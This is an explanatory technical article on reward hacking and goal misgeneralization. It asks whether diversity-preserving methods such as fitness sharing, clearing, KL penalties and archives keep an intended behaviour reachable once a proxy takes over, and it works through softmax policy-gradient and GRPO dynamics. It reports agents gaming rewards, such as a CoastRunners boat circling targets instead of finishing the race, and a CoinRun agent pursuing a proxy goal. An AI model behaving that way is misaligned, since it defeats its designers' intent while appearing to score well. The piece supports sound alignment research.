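# Can preserving solution diversity during training keep the intended behaviour reachable over a proxy?

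## Proxy behaviour, intended behaviour and what "reachable" means

Machine learning repeatedly adjusts a system to score well on a measure its designers chose. More than one behaviour can score well, and training often finds an easy behaviour that is close to what the designers wanted before it finds the intended one. Researchers in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have long suspected that this easy behaviour then displaces the alternatives from which the intended one could have developed, and they have built methods that preserve several solutions during training.

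The video game CoinRun provides a simple example of a near-miss. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agent (a system that acts in an environment) completed these levels competently. When the experimenters placed the coin at random, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

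That leaves open what the agent had learned, since "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the same runs. So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

In CoinRun, the *intended behaviour* is fetching the coin wherever it is. This is what the designers want the system to do, including in situations that training did not cover. Running right is a *proxy behaviour*, which means it differs from the intended behaviour but earns about as much reward in training, or more. Much of the literature also uses the term *proxy reward* for a score that stands in for what the designers value. A proxy reward is a flawed measure. CoinRun's reward did not have this flaw, since it was given only for the coin, but a proxy behaviour still arose.

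CoinRun shows that a proxy can end up controlling an agent's behaviour, but not that a coin-seeking agent existed during training and was then lost, since training may never have produced one.

### How training selects a behaviour

An evolutionary algorithm works on a *population* of candidate solutions, say 250 small neural networks. It tests each candidate and gives it a score, called its *fitness*. *Selection* gives high scorers many offspring and low scorers few or none, *mutation* makes small random changes to the offspring, and the new generation replaces the old one. Since the population has a fixed size, every extra copy of a successful candidate displaces another candidate. A candidate that behaves differently and scores slightly worse can disappear within a few generations, and its behaviour then returns only if mutations of the remaining candidates produce it again.

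Policy-gradient learning, the usual method for large neural networks, needs no population. It trains a single *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. The algorithm samples some answers from the policy, scores them, and shifts the network's parameters so that answers which beat a baseline become likelier and the others less likely. For a question x, an answer y with reward R(y), and a baseline b, the average shift is

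E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. The average runs over answers that the policy itself produces. An answer that never comes up contributes nothing of its own, and its probability moves only as a side effect of updates to other answers. Probabilities also have to sum to one, so a gain for one answer is a loss somewhere else.

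A language model is a policy in this sense, with the prompt as the situation and the written answer as the action. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the answer. *CLIPO* (2026) gives the typical cases as unit tests for code and equivalence checkers for mathematics, both of which return either right or wrong. Such a checker tests the end result, so two correct solutions that use quite different methods get the same score. A program that passes the unit tests without solving the intended problem also gets that score.

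Many RLVR systems use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Aᵢ is the *advantage* of answer i, which replaces R(y) − b in the update. Suppose a group has four answers, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Both right answers get +1 even if one used algebra and the other used trial and error. Groups in practice are larger; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

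### Three reward orderings

The harm from losing an alternative depends on the *reward ordering*, meaning whether the proxy or the intended behaviour scores higher in training when each is done well. A clumsy first attempt at the intended behaviour may score far below both.

**The intended behaviour scores higher.** In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, using the squared distance it covered in 15 seconds as the fitness. A steady walk scores highest on that measure, yet some runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Walking needs rhythmic leg movement, but early versions of that rhythm tend to end in a fall, so selection removes them. The short gait is a *local optimum*, a solution that small changes only make worse. Losing alternatives could block learning here, because the reward would lead to a steady walk if clumsy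 early versions survived long enough to improve.

In CoinRun, the proxy and the intended behaviour earn the same reward during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this case by calling a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such levels give no training signal against the proxy. Even if a designer preserved a coin-seeking agent throughout training, the reward would never favour it over an agent that pursues the proxy.

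When the proxy and the intended behaviour earn equal reward, something else has to decide between them, such as ease of learning or chance. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a feedback loop in which the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes grows at the expense of the rarer one. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), by contrast, GRPO does not favour either of two correct answers, and their shares shift through chance in sampling. In both accounts, the result does not depend on which answer the designers intended.

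**The proxy scores higher.** The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell in *AI Finds A Way*. The designers wanted a boat that finishes the race, but the reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and this earned more points than finishing the course could. Even if the training run had preserved a policy that finishes the race, further training on the same reward would have favoured circling.

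Researchers call that last situation *reward hacking*, and they usually call the CoinRun kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as an agent optimizing a reward that differs from the true one, and goal misgeneralization as an agent pursuing goals, once deployed, that are at odds with those in the training objective.

In practice, a narrow win for the intended behaviour can amount to a tie. If the coin stood somewhere else in one training level out of a thousand, fetching it would score only slightly higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat real training as a search that may stop at any policy within some tolerance of the best average reward. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere can count as good enough when the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no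 larger than that tolerance.

### The claim as a chain of steps

The idea that diversity protects the intended behaviour is really several claims in a row:

1. Training finds the proxy first, because it is simpler or pays off sooner.
2. The proxy spreads through the population, or takes up most of the policy's probability.
3. The alternatives disappear.
4. The intended behaviour needed one of those alternatives, as a starting point or as a component.
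5. If training had kept the alternatives, the intended behaviour would have stayed reachable.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, for models that reason about images. They argue that GRPO commits early to a few reasoning strategies, discards most of the others and gets stuck in local optima, and that a method that refined several strategies at once could find better solutions. Sinha and colleagues describe the spread in stages: one outcome is slightly ahead, its lead grows, the growing lead strengthens the updates in its favour, and the process reaches "a point of no return".

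An experimenter can easily check whether the proxy spreads and the alternatives disappear by counting solutions during training. It is much harder to establish whether the intended behaviour needed the lost alternatives, because it might develop from the proxy instead. For example, an agent that runs right in CoinRun can already jump gaps and dodge enemies, which is most of what fetching a coin requires. Training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere might teach it the rest.

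The final step is a counterfactual claim, so testing it requires two training runs that differ only in whether alternatives are preserved. Even a clear success would be ambiguous, because methods that preserve alternatives usually also increase exploration, which might have found the intended behaviour on its own.

The chain also depends on the intended behaviour scoring higher than the proxy. If it ties or scores lower, the first four steps could all be true and keeping the alternatives would still not make the intended behaviour prevail. The reward or the training situations would also have to change.

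### Reachability and the four places where an alternative can survive

A behaviour is *reachable* if continued training can still make it dominant within a practical budget. The definition needs a budget because random mutation would find nearly anything given unlimited time, so nearly every behaviour would count as reachable. Lehman and Stanley similarly call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. Reachability also depends on the reward used in continued training. For example, a coin-seeking agent may be unreachable on the original CoinRun levels but easy to obtain once the coin's position varies.

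The budget needed to reach the alternative depends on where, if anywhere, it still exists. It might be in **a population or an archive**. An archive stores past solutions separately from the current population or policy, so it can keep a candidate unchanged after selection has eliminated it. Evolutionary computation has long used archives, and *EliteReplay* (2026) applies a related idea to language model training: quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each behavioural kind. This kind of survival is the easiest to verify, because someone can retrieve the stored solution and run it.

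An alternative can also survive in **the policy's own samples**, as an answer that the policy still gives now and then. One common gauge is *policy entropy*, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

When two answers each have a 50% probability, the entropy is 1 bit. At 99% and 1% it is about 0.08 bits, and it is zero when one answer has all the probability. Entropy is a poor measure of what the answers have in common, though. A model that phrases a single method in a thousand ways has high entropy but only one *solution mode*, a class of correct answers that count as the same solution. *Mode collapse* is the concentration of probability on one or a few modes.

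The other common gauge is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct (Tian and colleagues call it acc@k). If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer type with a 1% chance per sample appears in 63% of batches of a hundred, while one with a one-in-a-million chance appears in about one batch in ten thousand. Both probabilities are above zero, but training on the model's own samples will regularly include the first type and almost never the second. Pass@k counts a correct answer by any route, so a high value does not prove that the model still produces answers by a particular route.

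The third place is **the network's internal features**, the patterns its inner layers compute. A network might still detect coins long after it has stopped acting on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a provisional definition that fits this case. By their definition, a model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to perform the task well quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. If the policy never displays such a capability, no amount of sampling can reveal it, so the evidence has to come from further training or from tests in unfamiliar situations. For instance, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train maze agents to seek one object and then another, and later offer them pairs of objects to see what is left of the earlier goal.

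Last, there is **an earlier saved model**. Training runs save copies of the network, and a copy from before the proxy behaviour took over still has whatever the current policy has lost. Going back to it discards what the policy has learned since.

A saved model can also act on training while it is under way, through the *KL penalty*. This term charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

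KL = Σ π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

If the reference policy gives two answers 50% probability each and the trained policy drops one entirely, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the penalty counted once for the whole answer, the penalty is less than 0.03, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. So the penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, but at that setting it only weakly discourages dropping an alternative.

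*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes omits the KL penalty. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* keeps the penalty but replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round. An alternative that the policy has lost by then is also missing from the new reference, and only an older checkpoint still has it.

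## How a common proxy reduces the learning signal for a rarer behaviour

Policy-gradient training learns from the policy's own answers, so a common behaviour gets more updates than a rare one. Its probability can therefore grow faster, even when the rare behaviour earns more reward. A model with only two or three possible behaviours is simple enough to show when this happens and how long it lasts.

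### The log-ratio equation

Suppose a policy chooses among a few outcomes, such as the intended behaviour, the proxy and failure. Each outcome i has an adjustable number zᵢ, called its *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Raising one outcome's logit makes that outcome more likely and all the others less likely. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

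If outcome i earns reward rᵢ, the policy's average reward is r̄ = Σ pₖrₖ. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on r̄. A small rise in zᵢ increases pᵢ at rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and reduces every other pₖ at rate pᵢpₖ. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the average reward. Time t here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, assuming small steps. Subtracting the equation for outcome j gives the speed at which one outcome gains on another:

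d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

This is the central theorem of Sinha and colleagues. It includes the probabilities because the policy produces outcome i in a fraction pᵢ of its samples, and only those samples directly raise zᵢ. If one outcome has twice the advantage of another but a tenth of the probability, its z therefore rises more slowly.

A different optimiser gives a different equation. The *natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, instead of how much it changes the logits. This cancels the factor pᵢ, and the log-ratio then changes at a rate equal to the reward difference:

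d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that this is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). It describes a very large population without mutation, in which types with above-average payoffs become more common.

The abstract of the paper by Sinha and colleagues describes the replicator form, in which the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference whatever the optimisation algorithm, but their theorem gives the softmax form. This matters because the two equations predict different outcomes for a rare behaviour that earns slightly more reward than the proxy. Under the replicator equation, the rare behaviour always gains on the proxy, while under the softmax equation it can fall further behind for a long time. When the rewards are equal,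 the ratio stays constant under the replicator equation but can shift towards the more common behaviour under the softmax equation.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) showed in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* how the extra factor slows learning in matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins if its coin matches the opponent's. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards, so the learner had to return to a choice it had nearly abandoned. Softmax policy gradient was slow to switch. With a third choice that always lost, softmax policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete steps, stayed constant.

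Hennes and colleagues turned this into a one-line change to the standard update for neural networks. When the algorithm has to learn from sampled actions, it must divide by an action's probability to give a rare action its full update, so a single sample of a 1% action counts a hundredfold. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that the resulting updates are noisier than those of softmax policy gradient, which also multiplies by the action's probability, so the two factors cancel.

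### A better behaviour that loses ground

Suppose the intended behaviour receives a reward of 1.0, the proxy 0.9 and failure 0, with starting probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%. The average reward is 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.455, so the advantage is 0.545 for the intended behaviour and 0.445 for the proxy. Multiplying each advantage by the behaviour's probability gives 0.027 for the intended behaviour and 0.200 for the proxy. The log of the ratio of the proxy's probability to the intended behaviour's therefore grows at about 0.17 per unit of time, even though the intended behaviour has the higher reward.

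At first both behaviours gain probability at the expense of failure. Solving the softmax equation numerically shows what happens afterwards:

| Time | Intended | Proxy | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 54.9% | 40.0% |
| 14 | 2.9% | 91.8% | 5.3% |
| 80 | 1.4% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| 250 | 1.1% | 98.6% | 0.3% |
| 1,030 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% |

The intended behaviour's probability peaks at about 5.1% and then falls by more than three-quarters. Its logit rises throughout because its advantage is always positive. But at time 14 its logit is rising by 0.004 per unit of time, while the proxy's is rising by 0.041. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the intended behaviour loses probability.

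If the policy never failed, the average reward would lie between the proxy's 0.9 and 1.0, so the proxy would have a negative advantage. Failures pull the average below 0.9, which gives the proxy a small positive advantage. The proxy's large probability then multiplies this advantage. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) calls this self-trapping and proposes an update that removes the influence of outcomes worse than the proxy.

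The intended behaviour starts to recover only after failure has become much less likely than the intended behaviour. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) derived a threshold for three outcomes with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Once p₁/p₃ reaches (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)), the probability of the best outcome has passed its lowest point. In this example, the threshold is 4.5 and the ratio starts at 0.1. If the proxy earned 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold would be 49.5, so a proxy with a reward closer to that of the intended behaviour would suppress the intended behaviour for longer.

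Mei and colleagues ran a similar case with three actions, which had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions' starting probabilities were 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was already near the optimum after 100 updates.

In the worked example, the intended behaviour becomes as probable as the proxy after 22 units of time under the replicator equation, compared with 1,030 under softmax. The exact ratio means little because the two methods' learning rates are not directly comparable. But the intended behaviour temporarily loses probability only under softmax.

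### How long the recovery takes

Now suppose that failure has disappeared, and only the intended behaviour and the proxy remain. Let p be the probability of the intended behaviour and Δ the reward gap in its favour. The advantages are Δ(1 − p) and −Δp, and the log-ratio equation becomes

d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = 2Δp(1 − p)

The right-hand side is always positive, so the intended behaviour gains from the start. It gains slowly when it is rare, because the equation for the probability itself is dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)². Halving a small p cuts its growth to about a quarter. Integrating from p up to one half gives the time the intended behaviour needs to draw level:

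T = (1 / 2Δ) · [ (1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) ]

With a gap of 0.1, this time is about 541 units if the behaviour starts at 1% and about 50,000 units if it starts at 0.01%. The first term dominates for small p, so a behaviour that is a hundred times rarer takes almost a hundred times as long. Under the replicator equation, the time is ln((1 − p)/p)/Δ, which gives 46 and 92 units, so making the behaviour a hundred times rarer only doubles the time. That comparison holds at any learning rate.

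Sinha and colleagues write that the feedback loop reaches a "point of no return", after which nothing in the objective can restore balance, and that each behaviour's starting probability times its advantage determines which one wins. In the three-outcome example, this product starts at 0.200 for the proxy and 0.027 for the intended behaviour, yet the intended behaviour eventually overtakes the proxy. So the claim is wrong when one behaviour earns a higher reward and training follows the exact gradient.

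Mei and colleagues proved that exact softmax policy gradient converges to the highest-reward action from any starting point if the policy has a separate logit for every action. After t units of training, the remaining shortfall is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time. In the three-outcome example, c is about 0.011, so 1/c² is about 7,600 and the bound barely limits the shortfall during the first few thousand units of training.

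"Point of no return" is more defensible as a description of training with a limited budget. Barzdukas and colleagues gave each stage of their language-model training between 200 and 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps. The worked example's time units don't convert directly into such steps, but a recovery that takes a hundred times as long can easily exceed a training budget. Learning can be far slower on tasks with many successive decisions. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), softmax policy gradient can need exponential time or more to get within a fixed distance of the best policy, because the best action's probability may come close to zero on the way.

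### Ties: amplification and drift

When the intended behaviour and the proxy earn the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and log(p_proxy/p_intended) changes at rate a(p_proxy − p_intended), where p is each behaviour's probability under the policy. As long as the policy still fails sometimes, a is positive, so the more common behaviour becomes even more likely relative to the other. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same expression for correct answers under GRPO, multiplied by the group size and the learning rate.

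Learning again depends on failures, because once every answer is correct, every advantage is zero and the exact gradient stops changing the policy. Lochab and colleagues note that this happens whether the policy always gives one correct answer or spreads its probability over all of them, and that the reward is the same in both cases. The outcome therefore depends on how much probability the most common correct answer gains before the policy stops giving wrong answers.

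Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the leader's ratio over a tied rival keeps growing, but left open whether the rival's share falls all the way to zero. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, state that it does. A short argument supports them:

1. The changes in the logits always add up to zero, because the advantages average to zero under the policy.
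2. The logit of failure falls without limit, so the logit of at least one correct answer must rise without limit.
3. For two tied answers, Barzdukas and colleagues show that exp(−zᵢ) − exp(−zⱼ) never changes. If both logits rose without limit, this difference would shrink to zero, which is impossible unless they started out equal.

So only the leader's logit can grow forever, and its share tends to 100%.

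The rarer answer's share approaches zero slowly, however. If two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, with failure at 50%, solving the equation puts the second answer at about 5.6% after 1,000 units of time and about 0.6% after 100,000. Its share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time, because the updates weaken as failures become rarer. Sinha and colleagues infer exponential divergence from the same theorem, but that would require the more common answer's update signal to stay constant or grow, and the signal fades as the average reward approaches that answer's own reward.

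In Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment, the policy collapsed much faster than this. An agent could reach either of two end points with equal rewards, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. Under GRPO, the agent found both early in training, then went almost entirely to the end point with more paths, even with an entropy bonus. Two differences between GRPO and the exact gradient could speed up the collapse. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages when failures are rare, and it works from small samples. To counter the collapse, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency, which cancels the factor pᵢ.

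In an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a language model learned the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours but could still be trained towards the other. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to imitate a mixture of three policies, each of which answers questions up to a cut-off year and refuses later ones. The policies with cut-offs in 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the mixture. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. The model improved on those questions but still did poorly on questions labelled 2026, as expected if the 2025 policy had remained more likely than the 2026 policy. Further training on 2026 questions improved performance on them. The scores alone can't show whether the 2026 policy survived the first stage at low probability or the model learned afresh to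 stop refusing.

Chance can also break a tie between correct answers. Suppose two correct answers are equally probable, but a group of 16 samples contains ten of one, four of the other and two failures. The update favours the first answer, making it more likely in the next group. This change in the answers' probabilities, which comes from sampling and is unrelated to reward, is called *drift*. Lochab and colleagues observed it in a small simulation with three correct outputs. GRPO started from equal probabilities and collapsed onto one arbitrary output.

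Biologists call the evolutionary counterpart *genetic drift*. In a population of 250 where every candidate has the same fitness and each offspring copies a random parent, a variant with a single copy has a 37% chance of leaving no offspring in the next generation. Without mutation, one variant eventually takes over, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its current share. An intended behaviour held by 5% of the population would therefore disappear in 95% of runs, without any selection against it. If two variants start with equal shares, one takes over after about 350 generations on average, and this time grows in proportion to the population size.

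Drift in a finite population has no preferred direction. In softmax policy gradient, chance creates the first small lead, and the updates described by the log-ratio equation then tend to enlarge it. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* describes GRPO as favouring neither correct answer on average, which matches the replicator equation with sampling noise added. If one answer starts out rarer, it sometimes wins under pure drift, but amplification makes that much less likely.

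### When the intended behaviour is missing from the sample

Calculations from the exact gradient assume that each update includes every outcome in proportion to its probability, but a GRPO update uses only a group of samples. The chance that the group contains the intended behaviour at least once follows the pass@k formula, with the group size G in place of k. For groups of 16, the size d'Aliberti and colleagues used, this chance is 15% when the behaviour's probability p is 0.01 and 0.16% when p is 0.0001. Their training visited each prompt eight times, giving 128 samples per prompt. If p stayed constant, the chance of the behaviour appearing at least once in those samples would be 72% at p = 0.01 and 1.3% at p = 0.0001.

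If a group contains no samples of the intended behaviour, that behaviour's logit does not change, because the group's advantages add up to zero. But if the group contains both proxies and failures, the proxy's logit rises, which lowers the intended behaviour's probability. If every sample is the proxy, all advantages are zero and nothing changes.

When an answer's probability is far below 1/G, its average update over many groups is still proportional to that probability, but sampling concentrates the update into rare, large steps. Lochab and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call the loss of such an answer irreversible because it receives effectively no gradient. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say more cautiously that recovery becomes unlikely. The simple model also gives every answer its own logit, whereas answers in a neural network share parameters, so training on other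 answers or prompts can raise or lower the probability of an answer that never appears.

GRPO's normalisation can make those rare steps large even when the reward gap is small. In a group with one intended answer at reward 1.0 and fifteen proxies at 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.024, so the intended answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each proxy gets −0.26. A reward gap of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

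Failures undo much of this benefit. If two of the proxies are replaced with failures at reward 0, the standard deviation rises to 0.30. The intended answer now gets 0.69 and each of the thirteen proxies gets 0.35, for a combined push of about 4.6 towards the proxy. A couple of failures are therefore enough to make the proxy's logit rise faster, even when the intended behaviour appears in the group. Larger groups would make rare behaviours appear more often, but they would also contain more proxies and failures. Replaying stored answers avoids the problem because a stored answer can receive an update without the policy having to produce it again.

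### Where the KL penalty pulls the policy

The calculations so far leave out the KL penalty. With it, training maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires R(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to have the same value for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

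The odds between two answers at the optimum are thus their odds in the reference model multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the reference model produces the intended behaviour once for every 20 times it produces the proxy, and the intended behaviour earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e, about 2.7, which raises the odds of the intended behaviour over the proxy to only 0.14 to 1. Even a perfectly trained policy still produces the proxy more often, because the penalty outweighs the extra reward. With β at 0.02, the multiplier is about 148, and the odds are 7.4 to 1 in favour of the intended behaviour. The two behaviours are equally likely when β is about 0.033.

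*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, because the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At a β of 0.001, the paper's example of a low setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The worse answer still has a probability above zero but will never be sampled in practice, so the second reading is the useful one for judging whether training can find a behaviour again.

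When the two behaviours earn equal reward, the exponential factor cancels and the optimum keeps the reference model's odds of 1 to 20 for any β. Weakening the penalty therefore does not help the rarer behaviour. But if amplification or drift has reduced the intended behaviour to one in a thousand, the penalised objective favours restoring the 1 to 20 odds. So in a tie too, the intended behaviour can recover however rare it has become, provided that the reference model is fixed and has both behaviours, and that updates are exact.

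The formula gives the policy that training converges to, but not how long convergence takes. Mei and colleagues studied the closely related entropy bonus, which corresponds to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. They proved that training with exact gradients then approaches its optimum exponentially fast, compared with a 1/t rate without the bonus. But the guaranteed speed is proportional to β and to the smallest probability that any action has during training, so recovery can still be slow when the penalty is weak and the behaviour is very rare. The bonus also shifts the optimum away from the highest-reward policy, and they suggest switching it off after a first phase, once the best action is also the most likely one.

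## Niching: how fitness sharing, crowding and clearing keep a second solution in the population

A KL penalty protects alternatives only indirectly, through a reference model. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of solutions, so its selection rules can protect a rare one. This guards against *premature convergence*, which *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) describes as a population collapsing to identical or very similar solutions before it has properly explored the alternatives. *Theory and Practice of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Computation* (Sudholt and Squillero, 2025) calls premature convergence the field's most difficult problem.

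Two species that eat different food can live in the same valley even if one is much better at feeding itself, because each competes mainly with its own kind. A single fitness score removes that protection, since every candidate competes with every other. *Niching* methods restore it by making similar solutions compete more with one another than with different ones.

### Fitness sharing

The best-known niching method is *fitness sharing*, which Goldberg and Richardson (1987), in *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodalfunction Optimization*, developed from an idea of John Holland's. It divides each solution's score by a measure of how many similar solutions the population contains:

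shared fitness of x = f(x) / Σ sh(x, y)

sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − (d(x, y)/σ)^α)

The sum runs over the whole population, including x itself. The distance between two solutions is d, and σ is the *sharing radius*, beyond which they do not affect each other. The exponent α is usually 1, so sh falls linearly from 1 for identical solutions to 0 at the radius. Ten identical solutions with no others within the radius each keep a tenth of their score.

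Suppose a population has 20 individuals, the proxy scores 0.9 and the intended behaviour 1.0. The two lie further apart than σ, and every individual shows exactly one of them. With 19 proxies and one intended individual, each proxy has a shared fitness of 0.9/19, or 0.047, and the intended one has 1.0. With ten of each, the values are 0.090 and 0.100, so the intended behaviour still has the advantage. With nine proxies and eleven intended individuals, they are 0.100 and 0.091, and the advantage has switched to the proxy. The balance lies where

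0.9/m = 1.0/(20 − m)

which gives m = 9.47 proxies and 10.53 intended individuals. Real populations contain whole individuals, so the counts fluctuate around these values.

The proxies' shared fitnesses add up to 0.9 however many proxies there are, because each of m proxies has 0.9/m. If individuals reproduce in proportion to shared fitness, a population of 19 proxies and one individual with the intended behaviour will therefore produce, on average, 9.5 proxies and 10.5 individuals with the intended behaviour. The chance that none of 20 independently drawn offspring shows the intended behaviour is about one in three million, compared with 32% without sharing.

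The way the algorithm draws offspring also affects how steady the counts are. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, tested sharing on functions with five peaks. A low-noise form of proportional selection gave the best results, while tournament selection, which picks the best of a few random candidates, produced large fluctuations and lost peaks in short runs.

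Sharing helps most when the intended behaviour still performs poorly. If an early version scores 0.3 and the proxy scores 0.9, a population of 20 settles at 5 individuals with the early version and 15 with the proxy, since 0.3/5 and 0.9/15 are both 0.06. A quarter of the population can then keep improving the early version, whereas ordinary selection would soon eliminate it. Lehman and Stanley's walking robot had no such protection for its early, unstable gaits.

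The same arithmetic prevents the intended behaviour from taking over once it is good, because a score 11% above the proxy's gives it only 11% more individuals. To end up with one behaviour, the designer has to switch sharing off or pick a winner, and picking by score selects the intended behaviour only if it scores higher than the proxy.

### Deterministic crowding and clearing

*Deterministic crowding* needs neither a radius nor, in its simplest form, a distance measure. It relies on the fact that a child usually resembles its parent:

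1. Pick a random individual and make a mutated copy.
2. If the copy scores at least as high as its parent, it takes the parent's place.
3. Otherwise, discard the copy.

So a good solution can never displace an unrelated one. When the algorithm also uses *crossover*, which combines two parents, each child competes with the parent it more closely resembles.

*Clearing*, which Alain Pétrowski introduced in 1996, uses a radius like fitness sharing but gives a niche's resources only to its best members. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, set it out as follows:

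1. Sort the population by score, highest first.
2. Let the best individual keep its score. It is a *winner*.
3. Among the individuals within distance σ of it, let the best ones keep their scores until the niche has κ winners, and set the others' scores to zero.
4. Move to the next individual that still has a score above zero, and repeat.

In the example with 20 individuals and κ = 1, one proxy and one intended individual keep their scores and the other 18 get zero. Those 18 cannot score any lower, so mutation can carry them through regions where ordinary selection would remove them.

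### TwoMax, the simplest near-correct proxy

Most of the mathematical results concern a small test problem called TwoMax. A solution is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. With 30 bits, a string with 20 ones scores 20, and so does a string with 10 ones. The all-zeros and all-ones strings are the two peaks, each scoring 30, and strings with 15 zeros and 15 ones form the valley between them.

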